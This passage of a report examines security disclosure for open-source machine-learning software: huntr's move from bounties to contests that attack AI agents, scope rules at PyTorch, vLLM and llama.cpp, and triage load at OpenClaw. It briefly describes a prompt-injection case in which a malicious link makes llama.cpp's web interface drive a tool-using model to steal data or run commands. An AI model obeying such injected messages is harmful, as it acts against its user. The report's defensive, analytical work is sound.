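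### The end of the open-source programme

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, acquired huntr in July 2025. In June 2026, huntr announced that it would replace bounties on open-source code with competitions. Contestants attack AI agents, such as an imitation stockbroker's assistant, that huntr runs in a closed test environment. Software checks whether each attack worked, and prizes depend on the contestant's rank.

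Huntr stopped taking new open-source reports on 30 June 2026 and locked the queue on 31 July. It promised to try to process as many waiting reports as possible, but any left over would stay private and earn nothing. Maintainers and reporters could read their old reports until 30 August, and huntr advised them to save copies. It also advised projects to switch to an alternative such as GitHub's private advisories.

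Huntr kept its programme for model files open but plans to turn it into a competition too. The programme covers flaws in formats such as pickle and Keras, including hidden behaviour planted in a model. According to huntr's *Select your report type*, the top reward was $3,000, twice the limit for open-source code.

Huntr gave the burden on maintainers as a major reason for the change. In *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, it also complained of "triage delays, duplicate reports, arguments over CVSS scores" and endless documentation. It didn't mention the flood of poor reports that Apache described. The two accounts are compatible, since a flood of poor reports would worsen triage delays. But Apache blamed what reporters were sending, while huntr blamed the format of bug bounties and promised researchers less paperwork. Huntr also had a business reason, because it wanted to put all its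 resources into the competitions and help Palo Alto Networks improve its AI security product.

The closure spared maintainers further bad reports, but it may also have left some good ones undisclosed. A flaw reported on 1 June would normally have become public on 30 August, but that deadline no longer applied if huntr hadn't finished processing the report by 31 July. Huntr said that keeping such reports private would protect the projects. This is true only if a maintainer had read the report or the reporter sent it again elsewhere. Huntr's older terms forbade reporters to tell third parties about a flaw before it became public, unless huntr agreed. It is unclear whether huntr would have enforced that rule against someone whose report it hadn't finished processing.

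### What the money bought

Bounties led people to serious flaws. OODA Loop reported that huntr's researchers had found four critical vulnerabilities in MLflow, including one that let a malicious configuration file run commands. MLflow's maintainers fixed all four in version 2.9.2. In December 2025 a researcher used huntr to report a flaw in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. According to eWEEK's *LangChain AI Vulnerability Exposes Millions of Apps*, the flaw put almost any LangChain application that processed untrusted data at risk. The company behind LangChain released fixes the same month. Some of Ayala and colleagues' interviewees also said outside attention had uncovered bugs up to ten years old. No one can know how many of these flaws people would have reported for free.

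LangChain's queue gives an idea of the cost. Huntr's *langchain-ai / langchain* lists 50 reports with dates between January 2024 and July 2025:

- 10 led to a CVE identifier, and nine of these show payments, for a total of $915.
- 15 were informative, 10 not applicable, five duplicates and three spam.
- Six were still pending, and the reporter had closed one.

Seven of the 15 informative reports carried a critical rating. None of the 10 successful ones did.

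Someone had to rule on 43 of these reports, which would take 43 to 344 hours at Aniszczyk and colleagues' estimate of one to eight hours each. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, since spam is quick to dismiss and huntr's staff may have handled some of the reports. The $915 went only to people whose reports succeeded. Each additional invalid report adds to the reviewers' work but not to the bounties paid. A finder risks only a little time and reputation by sending another doubtful report, and AI tools have reduced the time needed.

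LangChain moved away from paid reports in stages. In 2024, it replaced a security email address with huntr as its reporting channel in *Updated security policy*. It later asked reporters to file GitHub advisories and send an email, and in *Responsible Disclosure* it offered its own rewards for open-source flaws. Its current policy sends reporters to Intigriti, another bounty platform, where LangChain's open-source programme pays no bounties.

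Other bounty programmes were cut back or closed even though they had more money or a closer connection to the code. Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The website management system TYPO3 ended its public bounty after using up the year's budget, but its security team still reviews reports and credits researchers (TYPO3, 2026). The data-transfer tool curl also dropped its rewards. It briefly tried GitHub's private reporting, then returned to the bounty platform HackerOne without offering payment (curl, 2026).

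The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne manages, paused submissions after awarding more than $1.5 million since 2012. Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* quotes the organisers as explaining that the "balance between findings and remediation capacity in open source has substantively shifted". Bounties made most sense when few people had the skill or patience to search a project's code. If AI tools can now produce more findings than maintainers can fix, paying for more will mainly add to the backlog.

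A bounty can still be worthwhile if the payer also handles the review, checks each proof of concept before a maintainer sees it, and funds the repair. Maintainers have asked for something close to this. In Ayala and colleagues' second survey, they most wanted a way to ask security experts or other maintainers to review a report, followed by better reputation scores for hunters and then more financial incentives, such as rewards for fixes. Huntr did pay for fixes, but a typical bonus for a medium-severity flaw was $31.25, which had to cover writing and testing the repair, on top of at least an hour of unpaid review.

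## Deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability

Open WebUI and huntr agreed on what the software did but disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. A maintainer can reproduce the result a reporter described and still be right to reject the report.

Maintainers need a threat model to decide consistently whether a report describes a vulnerability. A threat model is a statement of which attackers and inputs the project defends against and which it leaves to the user. Maintainers can then compare what the attacker controlled at the start with what they gained, and check whether the project had promised to prevent it. For example, someone who can already run commands on a server gains nothing by crashing the inference engine, because they could have switched it off. If a stranger who can only send prompts can crash it, they have gained something, and whether this is a vulnerability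 depends on whether the maintainers promise to keep the server running.

Machine learning projects make different security promises, partly for technical reasons. Some model formats contain instructions, while others contain only numbers. The same engine may run on one person's laptop or on a cluster that serves thousands of strangers. Encrypting traffic inside a cluster slows down connections that developers have worked to make fast. Staffing also affects what a project promises, because each additional promise brings more reports to read.

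### PyTorch treats models as programs

In the *SECURITY.md* file for PyTorch 2.6.0, the maintainers write that "Pytorch models are programs", which fits the pickle format. They do not count anything covered in the file's section on using PyTorch securely as a vulnerability. That section also covers data privacy and the distributed features, which let several machines work on one model.

The rule settles many reports quickly. A report that an ordinary pickle file ran a command, for example, demonstrates behavior that the documentation already describes. The same reasoning applied to an advisory about PyTorch's RPC framework, which lets one machine call functions on another. The advisory described unsafe handling of incoming data in versions up to 2.3.1. According to GitLab's *PyTorch*, a list of advisories, it was withdrawn because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch".

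Reports about PyTorch's restricted loader had a different outcome. The option `weights_only=True` tells PyTorch to load the numbers in a file and refuse the rest. OSV's *PyTorch*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, includes one reporter's text. The reporter began by pointing out that PyTorch's own documentation treated this option as safe, so users relied on it for protection. The reporter had found that a file could still run commands. In January 2026, OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) recorded another flaw in the same option, with a severity score of 8.8.

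Without that option, a malicious file that ran commands would not have counted as a vulnerability, even if the attacker and the damage were identical, because PyTorch had promised protection only when the option was used. The first of these reports began by quoting the project's promise, and other reporters can do the same before showing how the software breaks it. This leaves much less room for dispute about whether the behavior is a vulnerability.

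### vLLM trusts its internal network

vLLM's *Security Policy* refers readers to vLLM's own security guide for its assumptions and to PyTorch's policy for advice on handling models. Red Hat sells products that include vLLM and describes the project's approach in *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025). It stresses performance, and administrators are responsible for providing a secure environment.

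The most important assumption is that a cluster's internal network is isolated. When a model is too large for one machine, vLLM can divide the work among several, called nodes. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that all communication between nodes is insecure by default and that operators must put the nodes on an isolated network. vLLM should withstand an attacker who sends prompts through the public interface, but operators are responsible for keeping attackers off the internal network.

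vLLM's vulnerability management team places each accepted report in one of four severity categories. The category normally determines whether developers write the fix in private.

| Category | Typical flaw | Usual CVSS score | Where developers write the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A remote attacker runs code or takes full control without an account or a victim's help | 9.0 or more | In private |
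| High | An attacker runs code, but only in limited circumstances such as a multi-node deployment | 7.0 to 8.9 | In private |
| Moderate | An attacker interrupts the service but cannot run code or steal data | 4.0 to 6.9 | In a public pull request |
| Low | A minor information leak, or a flaw that needs local or privileged access and achieves little | Below 4.0 | In a public pull request |

vLLM's maintainers argue that flaws in the two lower categories need no embargo, and that working in public speeds up review and adoption. The team can make exceptions, for instance if attackers are already using a flaw. Still, a company that runs a public chatbot may learn of a flaw that can crash it only when everyone else does, before a release contains the fix. The team sometimes warns selected organisations privately a few days ahead, even of moderate flaws. Organisations can apply for these warnings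 if they have a large deployment, an established security team or a record of steady contributions, so a small operator will probably not receive them.

The High category includes code execution in multi-node deployments, even though the guide tells operators to isolate the nodes. A flaw on a network that the project assumes is trusted can therefore still count as a vulnerability.

### A CVE for an insecure default

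CVE-2025-47277 concerned PyNcclPipe, an experimental vLLM feature that moved the KV cache between machines. The KV cache stores intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. An attacker who could connect to PyNcclPipe could take control of the server by sending malicious data. On its own, this was the kind of danger vLLM had warned about when it told operators to isolate the nodes.

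Operators also had a setting, `--kv-ip`, for the network address that the cache transfer should use. vLLM's *Security Guide* (2025), which the maintainers merged on 28 April 2025, listed it among the options for communication between nodes. But PyNcclPipe ignored the setting and listened on every network the machine was connected to. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 567* attributes this to a default in PyTorch. Three parties reported the flaw independently, and Red Hat published its bulletin on 22 May.

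As Red Hat explained, a deployment was at risk only if it met four conditions:

- It used vLLM's older V0 engine.
- It used PyNcclPipe in versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4.
- The machine was connected to some network other than the isolated one.
- The operator relied on `--kv-ip` to keep out data from untrusted networks.

The last condition explains why this was a vulnerability under vLLM's own threat model. An operator who connected the machine to an open network and took no precautions had ignored the guide, but an operator who set `--kv-ip` had used a protection that vLLM offered and that didn't work.

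vLLM's *Security Guide* gave the setting's default value as 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to connect to itself. An operator who read that and left the setting unchanged could reasonably conclude that other machines couldn't connect. The case for a CVE identifier is stronger because the documentation misstated the insecure default.

Red Hat rated the impact as moderate because its products don't enable multi-node deployments by default. Under vLLM's current categories, code execution in a multi-node deployment would normally be rated high. Both ratings can be right, since Red Hat was rating the danger to its own customers.

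OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, which has a score of 8.0, describes a related flaw that also concerns traffic between nodes under the V0 engine. In this case, the maintainers acknowledged the flaw but decided not to fix it, because V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and a fix would have required invasive changes. They told users to secure the network.

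PyTorch's RPC framework and both vLLM features trusted data from other machines. One case ended in a withdrawn advisory, one in an advisory without a fix, and one in an advisory with a fix. As the unfixed vLLM flaw shows, maintainers can call something a vulnerability without committing to repair it. The advisory still helps users because their scanners can alert them to the flaw.

### How llama.cpp narrowed its scope

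llama.cpp's maintainers describe themselves as volunteers who work on a "reasonable-effort basis". On 11 January 2026 they changed their security policy twice. The maintainer ngxson proposed the first change under the title *security: narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability* (2026). A colleague, ServeurpersoCom, approved and merged it the same day, and later explained that it was urgent. The second change spelled out which parts of the server were excluded.

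The table compares llama.cpp's earlier policy, from build 7593, with the revised one in build 8064.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | The whole project, except for risks left to users | `src`, `ggml`, `gguf-py` and parts of `tools/server`, with the same exception |
| Server exclusions | None listed | The web interface, experimental features, features not recommended for untrusted environments, and denial of service |
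| Proof of concept | No stated requirement | A working script or attached files |
| Use of AI | Allowed for finding flaws and writing reports, if the reporter disclosed it and checked the result thoroughly | Allowed only as an aid; no reports written entirely by AI |
| Problems out of scope | No stated channel | A public issue, or a report to the outside project for code in `vendor` |

The covered directories contain the main library, the `ggml` code for calculations and file reading, the Python tools for GGUF model files, and the server. Example programs and the shared code in `common` are not covered. Reporters still send covered vulnerabilities through a private GitHub advisory, and the maintainers still ask for at least 90 days to work on a fix.

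The maintainers discussed the server exclusions in *security: make it clear about subtopics in server* (2026). ngxson was planning to support MCP, a protocol that connects models to outside tools, in a way that would let the server start other programs. This would be unsafe on a public server, but ngxson intended it for people who use llama.cpp like a desktop application. ngxson wanted the exclusion in place before the feature existed so that people wouldn't report problems with MCP as vulnerabilities.

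ServeurpersoCom agreed that the design was fine on a single machine, but considered a separate web server, such as Apache or Nginx, essential for handling logins, encryption and traffic limits if others could reach the server. ngxson replied that nobody would use the feature if users had to set up a separate web server themselves. As a simple alternative, llama.cpp could require an API key, a kind of password for programs, whenever users made the server available beyond their own machine.

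ngxson thought the policy should cover the server only when someone deployed it on a public network. As an example of what would remain in scope, ngxson cited an existing advisory for a flaw that Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026) lists as CVE-2026-21869. The server didn't check that a number in a request was zero or more, and a negative one could corrupt its memory.

However, this goal conflicts with other advice in the policy. A 2025 edit to llama.cpp's security policy added advice not to run the server on an untrusted network at all. That advice remains in the section on secure use, and the maintainers state that none of the topics in that section count as vulnerabilities. Taken literally, the policy covers the server but excludes the deployments that ngxson wanted to protect. ngxson's comment in an old pull request discussion makes the intention clear, but few reporters will look for it there.

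### Five reports under the January policy

The following reports are invented. The last column applies the January policy as written.

| Report | Relevant rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's request makes the server write outside its memory | The server is covered, and no exclusion applies | A private advisory with a working proof of concept |
| A request stops the server, with no sign of further harm | Denial of service in the server is excluded | A public issue |
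| A bundled outside library mishandles an image | Code in `vendor` belongs to another project | A report to that library's maintainers |
| A malicious model file makes the GGUF parser write outside its memory | The parser is in `ggml`, but users must isolate untrusted models | Unclear |
| An AI tool finds an error in `src` and writes the whole report, without a proof of concept | The code is covered, but the report breaks two requirements | The maintainers may close it, even if the error is real |

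Crash reports need care because a crash is often the first visible sign of memory corruption. A reporter who sees the server stop may not know whether they have found a harmless failure or a serious flaw like CVE-2026-21869. Reporting a serious flaw on the public tracker reveals it before a fix exists, so a reporter who can't tell should start with the private channel.

The reporter who used the AI tool can still make the finding acceptable by reproducing the error and rewriting the report themselves. This takes time, but otherwise a maintainer would have to do it. The requirement is harder to meet for someone who has read the code correctly but can't build a reliable demonstration, for example because the flaw appears only when two operations run at the same time. The maintainers reserve the right to close such a report but don't have to.

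Bugs triggered by a model file are hard to classify. The policy lists untrusted models among the topics that don't count as vulnerabilities, which suggests reporting such a bug as an ordinary public issue. But the maintainers also cover the directory containing the parser that reads model files. A parser error matters for security mainly when the file comes from an untrustworthy source, so covering the parser would achieve very little if all such files were out of scope.

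A narrower reading makes more sense. The maintainers recommend running untrusted models in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage they can do, to protect against "potentially malicious code". A GGUF file is supposed to contain data. When a pickle file runs a command, the format is working as designed, but when a GGUF file does so, the parser has failed. PyTorch's rule that models are programs therefore doesn't transfer easily to llama.cpp. (Repositories that ship a model together with its own code are another matter.)

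Past cases support this reading. OSV's *Integer Overflow in GGUF Parser can lead to Heap Out-of-Bounds Read/Write* (2025) describes a memory error that llama.cpp fixed in July 2025 and that received both a GitHub advisory and a CVE identifier. The fix missed some places, and Intruder, a security company that tracks CVE records, lists a later flaw that bypassed it, as well as a third memory error that a model file could trigger. llama.cpp fixed both of these flaws. Their identifiers date from March 2026, two months after the policy change, according to *llama.cpp — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*.

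GitHub supplied both records. It usually does so at a project's request, so llama.cpp's maintainers probably accepted the reports as vulnerabilities. Someone with a similar finding should report it privately and mention these cases.

Both llama.cpp flaws scored 7.8. PyTorch's January flaw scored 8.8, although it also required a victim to load a malicious file. Its score is higher because the PyTorch rating treats the attack as coming over the network, while the llama.cpp ratings treat it as local. A maintainer who compares the scores could easily take the higher one to mean that the PyTorch flaw is more dangerous.

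The *Security Policy* of quant.cpp, a smaller engine that reads the same format, avoids the ambiguity in a few lines. It states that the program processes untrusted model files, names the parser as a possible point of attack, and commits the project to taking memory corruption seriously. The project has published no advisories, so there is little evidence of how it applies this commitment.

### Reports that fall outside the scope

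A problem with llama.cpp's web interface tested the new exclusions in July 2026. *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026) warned that a malicious link could submit a message in the user's name. If the user had let the model run tools, an attacker could steal data or run commands on the server. The interface asks for permission before each use of a tool, unless the user has turned that off.

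Corona filed a public issue, following the project's security instructions, and also wrote to a public security mailing list. The message included precautions, such as disabling the web interface or keeping the permission requests on, but no fix. Users who saw it could protect themselves at once, but most users of the web interface probably don't follow a security mailing list.

The maintainers may have closed the private channel by then. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation (Reachable Assertion DoS)*, a report posted on Hugging Face about a crash in llama.cpp, describes the private disclosure programme as disabled and quotes the project as announcing that "Emails will be ignored" and asking for fixes as public pull requests. This account is second-hand, but Corona's public issue would have been correct under the January policy too. Anyone with a new finding should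 check the current policy before reporting it.

The person who reported the crash planned to send it to huntr instead, where they hoped for a bounty. They acknowledged that some reviewers might consider the crash deliberate defensive behaviour, since llama.cpp stops when it can't get the memory a file requires. They argued that it still mattered to a company that loads its customers' model files, because one small file could take down the whole service. This would have been another unclear case under the January policy. The exclusion for denial of service applies only to the server, and the crash was in `ggml`, but triggering it required an untrusted model.

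Narrowing the scope also didn't stop other organisations from issuing CVE identifiers for excluded problems:

- In August 2026, a crash in the template parser received one, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026) records. The parser is in `common`, which the policy doesn't cover. Someone had told the project through a public issue and received no reply. The severity score was only 1.9.
- In September, a flaw that let a remote attacker disrupt one of the server's functions received another, according to Akaoma's *ggml CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*. This was denial of service, which the policy excludes.
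- The same day, MITRE assigned an identifier for a failed safety check in the file reader. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) gives a score of 7.5, based on a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability. That looks like a mistake, since a failed check of this type normally stops the program and reveals nothing.

Even if maintainers decline a report, the flaw may therefore still appear in databases, with a description and score they had no part in producing. Users whose scanners flag it are likely to ask the maintainers about it. For a minor crash, publishing a short advisory might take less time than answering those questions.

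### The dispute over Ray

The best-known argument about intended behaviour concerns Ray, Anyscale's framework for spreading Python and machine learning work over many machines. Anyone who could reach a Ray cluster's job interface could run code on the cluster without logging in. GCVE's *CVE-2023-48022* lists this behaviour in versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 and gives it a severity score of 9.8.

Anyscale disputed the identifier because running user-submitted code is Ray's purpose and the documentation told operators to keep clusters inside a strictly controlled network. This position is defensible by the reasoning that PyTorch and vLLM apply to traffic between machines. An attacker who can reach the interface has already got past the only barrier that Ray's developers relied on.

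But many operators had left that interface open to the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent months breaking into exposed clusters, stealing credentials and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo called the campaign ShadowRay, partly because many scanners didn't flag a vulnerability that the vendor disputed. Operators who relied on them got no alert, even though the documentation contained the relevant warning.

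Anyscale then released a tool for checking whether a cluster was open to the internet. In late 2025, Ray gained built-in token authentication, which was off by default at release. Anyscale did not have to concede that the original behaviour was a vulnerability to make these changes, and the changes helped operators more than the argument over the identifier had.

### What a narrow scope saves and what it costs

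A narrow scope helps volunteers who are short of time, because a clear rule can let them settle in minutes a report that might otherwise take hours to evaluate. How much time this saves at llama.cpp is unknown, because the maintainers gave no figures when they discussed the server exclusions.

Warning users about a risk can also be more honest than promising to protect them from it. llama.cpp's maintainers say that no reliable method exists for detecting malicious models, so a promise to protect users from all of them would be false, and users who believed it might not use a sandbox. vLLM's warning about traffic between nodes is similarly useful because an operator who reads it knows to take precautions.

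Many of the people at risk will never read llama.cpp's security policy. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, point out that llama.cpp runs inside Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects, and that people commonly run its server without authentication. Their company, Cyera, sells security products and has an interest in such findings. It also quarreled with the maintainers, who closed several of its reports without a fix. But it is hard to dispute that llama.cpp is widely used inside other software, and someone who installs a desktop chat application has no reason to open the security policy of an engine inside it.

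ngxson's argument about Nginx applies here as well. If users won't configure a web server to get a feature they want, they are unlikely to build an isolated network because a document recommends it. Maintainers can reasonably decline responsibility for a careless deployment. When careless deployments are common, though, a scope rule mostly decides who is to blame for a break-in and does little to prevent it.

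Maintainers can limit their work and still inform users. Both vLLM and llama.cpp normally handle server crashes in public, which avoids an embargo. vLLM still counts a crash as a vulnerability of moderate severity, so it can publish an advisory that reaches operators through their scanners. llama.cpp treats a crash as an ordinary bug, so operators have to notice it in the issue tracker or the release notes. vLLM's approach takes somewhat more work because someone has to write the advisory.

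If a threat model assumes a private network, the software can help enforce that assumption. A server could accept connections only from its own machine by default, and require an API key before it accepts outside connections. ngxson suggested a version of this for llama.cpp. It would protect people who never read the policy, and maintainers could more fairly dismiss a report about an open server, because the operator would have had to turn off a protection to create the problem.

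## Sorting reports with limited maintainer time

A clear scope lets maintainers settle many reports quickly, but someone still has to read, understand and answer each one. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF estimates that a popular open-source project used to get two or three reports a week, and a less popular one got one a month. He estimates that each report takes two to eight hours, so a popular project needed 4 to 24 hours of work a week. Some projects now receive hundreds of reports at once.

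The OpenClaw agent is the best-documented case in machine learning. It received more than a thousand private reports in under four months, and its maintainers have published their figures and triage procedure.

### The steps and the skills they need

| Step | What it takes | What tends to slip when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Someone who watches the queue | The reporter hears nothing and may publish |
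| Check for duplicates | A good memory of past reports, or a good search | Two people investigate the same bug |
| Reproduce | The right version, hardware and settings, and the ability to read attack code | A real flaw gets rejected because it didn't appear at the first attempt |
| Rate severity | Knowledge of how people actually run the software | The reporter's own rating stands |
| Assign | Knowledge of who understands the faulty code | Everyone assumes that someone else is fixing it |
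| Close with a reason | Familiarity with the security policy, and tact | The reporter argues, resubmits or asks another organisation for a CVE identifier |

A volunteer who has never read the code can acknowledge reports. The later steps need people who know the project well, usually the same people who write its features.

OpenClaw's *Security Triage*, a written procedure for reviewing private advisories, lets reviewers close a report on four grounds: it is a duplicate, the released software doesn't behave as described, the security policy excludes the problem, or a fix arrived before any affected release. Reviewers check for duplicates by searching published advisories and older fixed bugs. Some duplicates still reach public databases. OSV's *GHSA-8mr2-f9wf-hcfq* (2026), for example, is a second entry for a flaw in how OpenClaw reused a login token. It appeared on 21 March 2026 and was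 withdrawn three days later.

The last of the four grounds is easy to misapply. A maintainer who tests a report against the newest development code may close it because the flaw is gone, even though the latest release still contains the flaw. *Security Triage* therefore tells reviewers to check which releases contain the fix and to keep the report open if users are still exposed.

Reviewers first compare the report with the threat model, then check the released version, and then examine the attack. This order saves time because the early checks are quick. Suppose, hypothetically, that a scope check takes 10 minutes and settles 40% of reports, while reproduction takes two hours and settles half. Checking scope first takes an average of 10 + 0.6 × 120 = 82 minutes per report, compared with 120 + 0.5 × 10 = 125 minutes when starting with reproduction.

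OpenClaw's security policy moves some of this work to the reporter. For the fastest triage, a report should name the exact file, function and lines, the tested version, and include a proof of concept that works on a current version. It should also show which of OpenClaw's documented trust boundaries the attack crosses and explain why none of the exclusions applies. An honest reporter can do this in perhaps an hour, but it is much harder for someone who has only pasted in scanner output.

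After these checks, OpenClaw's *Incident response* assigns each security incident an owner, whose tasks depend on the severity. Critical and high-severity flaws get a patched release as fast as practical, and the rest wait for the normal release. A reviewer who closes a report should cite the relevant code, the affected or fixed release, and the earlier advisory if there is one. This takes longer than writing "invalid", but it leaves less to dispute because the reporter can check the reasoning.

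### More than a thousand reports by April

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It is a personal assistant that runs on the user's device and takes instructions through messaging apps, so it often holds passwords and can run commands. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. By 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, and more than 80,000 recorded code changes.

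In a conference talk, Steinberger said OpenClaw had received 1,142 security advisories, or about 16.6 a day, according to the organiser's summary (AI Engineer, *State of the Claw*, 2026). Of these, 99 were rated critical. The maintainers had published roughly 469 and closed 60%.

The summary doesn't give the period these figures cover, but it was most likely 31 January to 9 April. Dividing 1,142 by 16.6 a day gives about 69 days, and the earliest of the 602 published advisories that *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected dates from 31 January. A 69-day period starting then ends on 9 April. Steinberger called the project five months old, which puts the talk in April. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April, almost exactly the number Steinberger gave for published advisories, so his figures probably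 date from shortly before 15 April.

If so, the daily rate may be too high. In a later post, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw counts reports from 10 January, three weeks before it published any. If the 1,142 include those early reports, they averaged 12.7 a day over 90 days.

An average also understates the workload in the busiest weeks. *A Security Analysis* divides the 470 advisories into three waves. The first, from a coordinated audit, brought 73 in 17 days. The second brought 150 in 12 days, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first. The third brought 247 in about six and a half weeks.

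OpenClaw's post gives a fuller count for 30 April. The right-hand column and the number of undecided reports follow by subtraction.

| | All reports | Rated critical | All other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received since 10 January | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) | 521 (43%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) | 651 (54%) |
| Undecided | 28 | 0 | 28 |

Steinberger's 60% was evidently rounded too. Of the 1,142 advisories, 469 were published, so the maintainers could have closed at most 59%.

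Many of the rejected reports described OpenClaw's intended behavior. Steinberger's examples include "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, or running commands on someone else's machine) and reports in which the attacker already had the access token. OpenClaw's threat model assumes one trusted person per agent. Anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also gives them access to its tools, which the project doesn't count as a flaw.

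The 57% may overstate the share of false reports, though, because OpenClaw's procedure also closes duplicates and bugs that never reached a release, and the post doesn't give the number of these among the 746. The 87% for critical reports probably overstates the problem too. If a maintainer lowered the rating of a real but exaggerated flaw before publishing it, GitHub would presumably no longer count it as critical.

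OpenClaw's public tracker shows a similar split. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's security, collected 358 public issues with a security label and kept 180 as concrete security reports after a manual check. The maintainers had closed 137 of those 180.

Professional reviewers sent OpenClaw far fewer reports, and most were valid. The security company Trail of Bits audited the project under an OpenAI programme, combining AI-assisted searches with human review. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities across 27 private advisories. Two were high-severity and none were critical.

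### How many people the queue needs

At Robinson's two to eight hours a report, handling 16.6 reports a day takes 33 to 133 hours of work. If one person can review reports for six hours a day, that work requires about 6 to 22 people. Because reports also arrive at weekends, a team that works five days a week would need about 8 to 31 people to keep up.

Few reports need the same amount of time, so a slightly more detailed formula is useful:

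H = n × [c × q + (1 − c) × t]

H is the hours needed per day, n is the number of reports, c is the share that reviewers can close quickly, q is the time a quick closure takes, and t is the time a full review takes. If reviewers close 60% of reports in half an hour each, the total is 18 to 58 hours per day, or about 3 to 10 people.

The table separates duplicates from other invalid reports. The assumed shares of all reports are 10% for duplicates, as in huntr's list of LangChain reports, and 50% for other invalid reports.

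| How reviewers handle the queue | Hours a day | People at six hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every report | 33–133 | 6–22 |
| Duplicates recognised in 15 minutes, full review of the rest | 30–120 | 5–20 |
| Duplicates recognised in 15 minutes, other invalid reports rejected in 30 | 18–58 | 3–10 |
| Duplicates and invalid reports take no time at all | 13–53 | 2–9 |

Recognising duplicates saves little time when only one report in ten is a duplicate. If the share were 30%, the second row would fall to between 24 and 94 hours. Fast rejection saves much more. But the last row is still a heavy load for volunteers, and filtering can't reduce it further because all the remaining reports are valid. The estimate covers only review, and writing and testing the fixes takes additional time.

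The range is wide because Robinson's estimate is rough. He also co-wrote *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, which gives one to eight hours, so the two figures are not independent. Ellis (2026) points out in *Needle problem?* that obvious junk is quick to close, while a plausible but wrong report can take a skilled person an hour. Ellis helped build the review queues at Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company. Every plausible report there got a skilled person's time because, according to Ellis, the designers' main aim was never to dismiss a real vulnerability.

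Ellis also relays figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions had grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem didn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42%, then fell to 24%. Even at 24%, engineers would spend at least 2,400 hours a month on such reports, roughly equivalent to 15 full-time employees.

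Rejecting reports quickly risks missing real vulnerabilities. If OpenClaw's reviewers closed ten reports a day, spending half an hour on each, and were wrong about 5% of them, they would dismiss a real vulnerability every two days on average. Ellis considers such a mistake worse than a wasted hour. The bug stays in the software, the researcher may stop reporting to that project, and the next person to find the bug may exploit it.

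### Who did the work at OpenClaw

By the end of April, OpenClaw's maintainers had decided all but 28 of the 1,309 reports, averaging between 11 and 12 decisions a day since 10 January. By Robinson's figures, that work would have occupied 4 to 15 people. Either that many people were deciding reports, or they worked faster than Robinson estimated. We don't know how often their decisions were wrong.

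The post describes "an army of maintainers" but doesn't give their number. Most have other jobs. Some of those jobs are at companies with an interest in OpenClaw, and several companies have lent staff or services:

- NVIDIA provided engineers, who helped review reports and strengthen the code.
- Tencent added full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, the site where users share add-ons, as well as a direct line to its own security team.
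- OpenAI, where Steinberger works, supplies computing for AI models and a tool that searches the code for flaws.
- GitHub and Microsoft helped through a fund that gives maintainers security training and contacts.

The maintainers also use software to sort issues and proposed changes. Steinberger used to make releases alone and now shares the job with an employee of the OpenClaw Foundation, an independent body meant to keep the project from depending on any one company. In the talk, he said the project needed full-time staff, because the head of a foundation can't direct volunteers the way an employer directs employees.

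He also said reports rarely came with a usable fix and that hurried fixes could break the product. In OpenClaw's post, he wrote of security advisories, "Five times a year was annoying; fifteen times a day breaks the process". Some fixes removed features for ordinary users to stop attacks that matter mainly when several people share an agent. The maintainers accepted this tradeoff because companies now use OpenClaw that way.

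Reports seem to have slowed after the talk. If Steinberger's total dates from 9 April, only 167 more arrived in the following three weeks, or about eight a day. OpenClaw attributes the decline to its improved security. A clearer policy may also have discouraged weak reports, and some early reporters may have moved on. Publication appears to have slowed too. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that GitHub's reviewed database listed 629 OpenClaw advisories from 2026 by 23 September, only slightly more than the 602 the project had published by mid-May. However, the counts come from different lists, and GitHub may not have reviewed every advisory. OpenClaw was still the largest single contributor to the database that year, with 6% of the total.

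Few other projects can expect as much help as OpenClaw received. Companies supported it partly because they or their customers use it, and many wanted to be associated with such a popular project. A small library that receives a hundred reports in one week doesn't offer companies similar benefits.

### When the bug is real but the severity is wrong

Reviewers at OpenClaw can also keep a report open but narrow it when the flaw is real but the reporter has exaggerated what an attacker could do.

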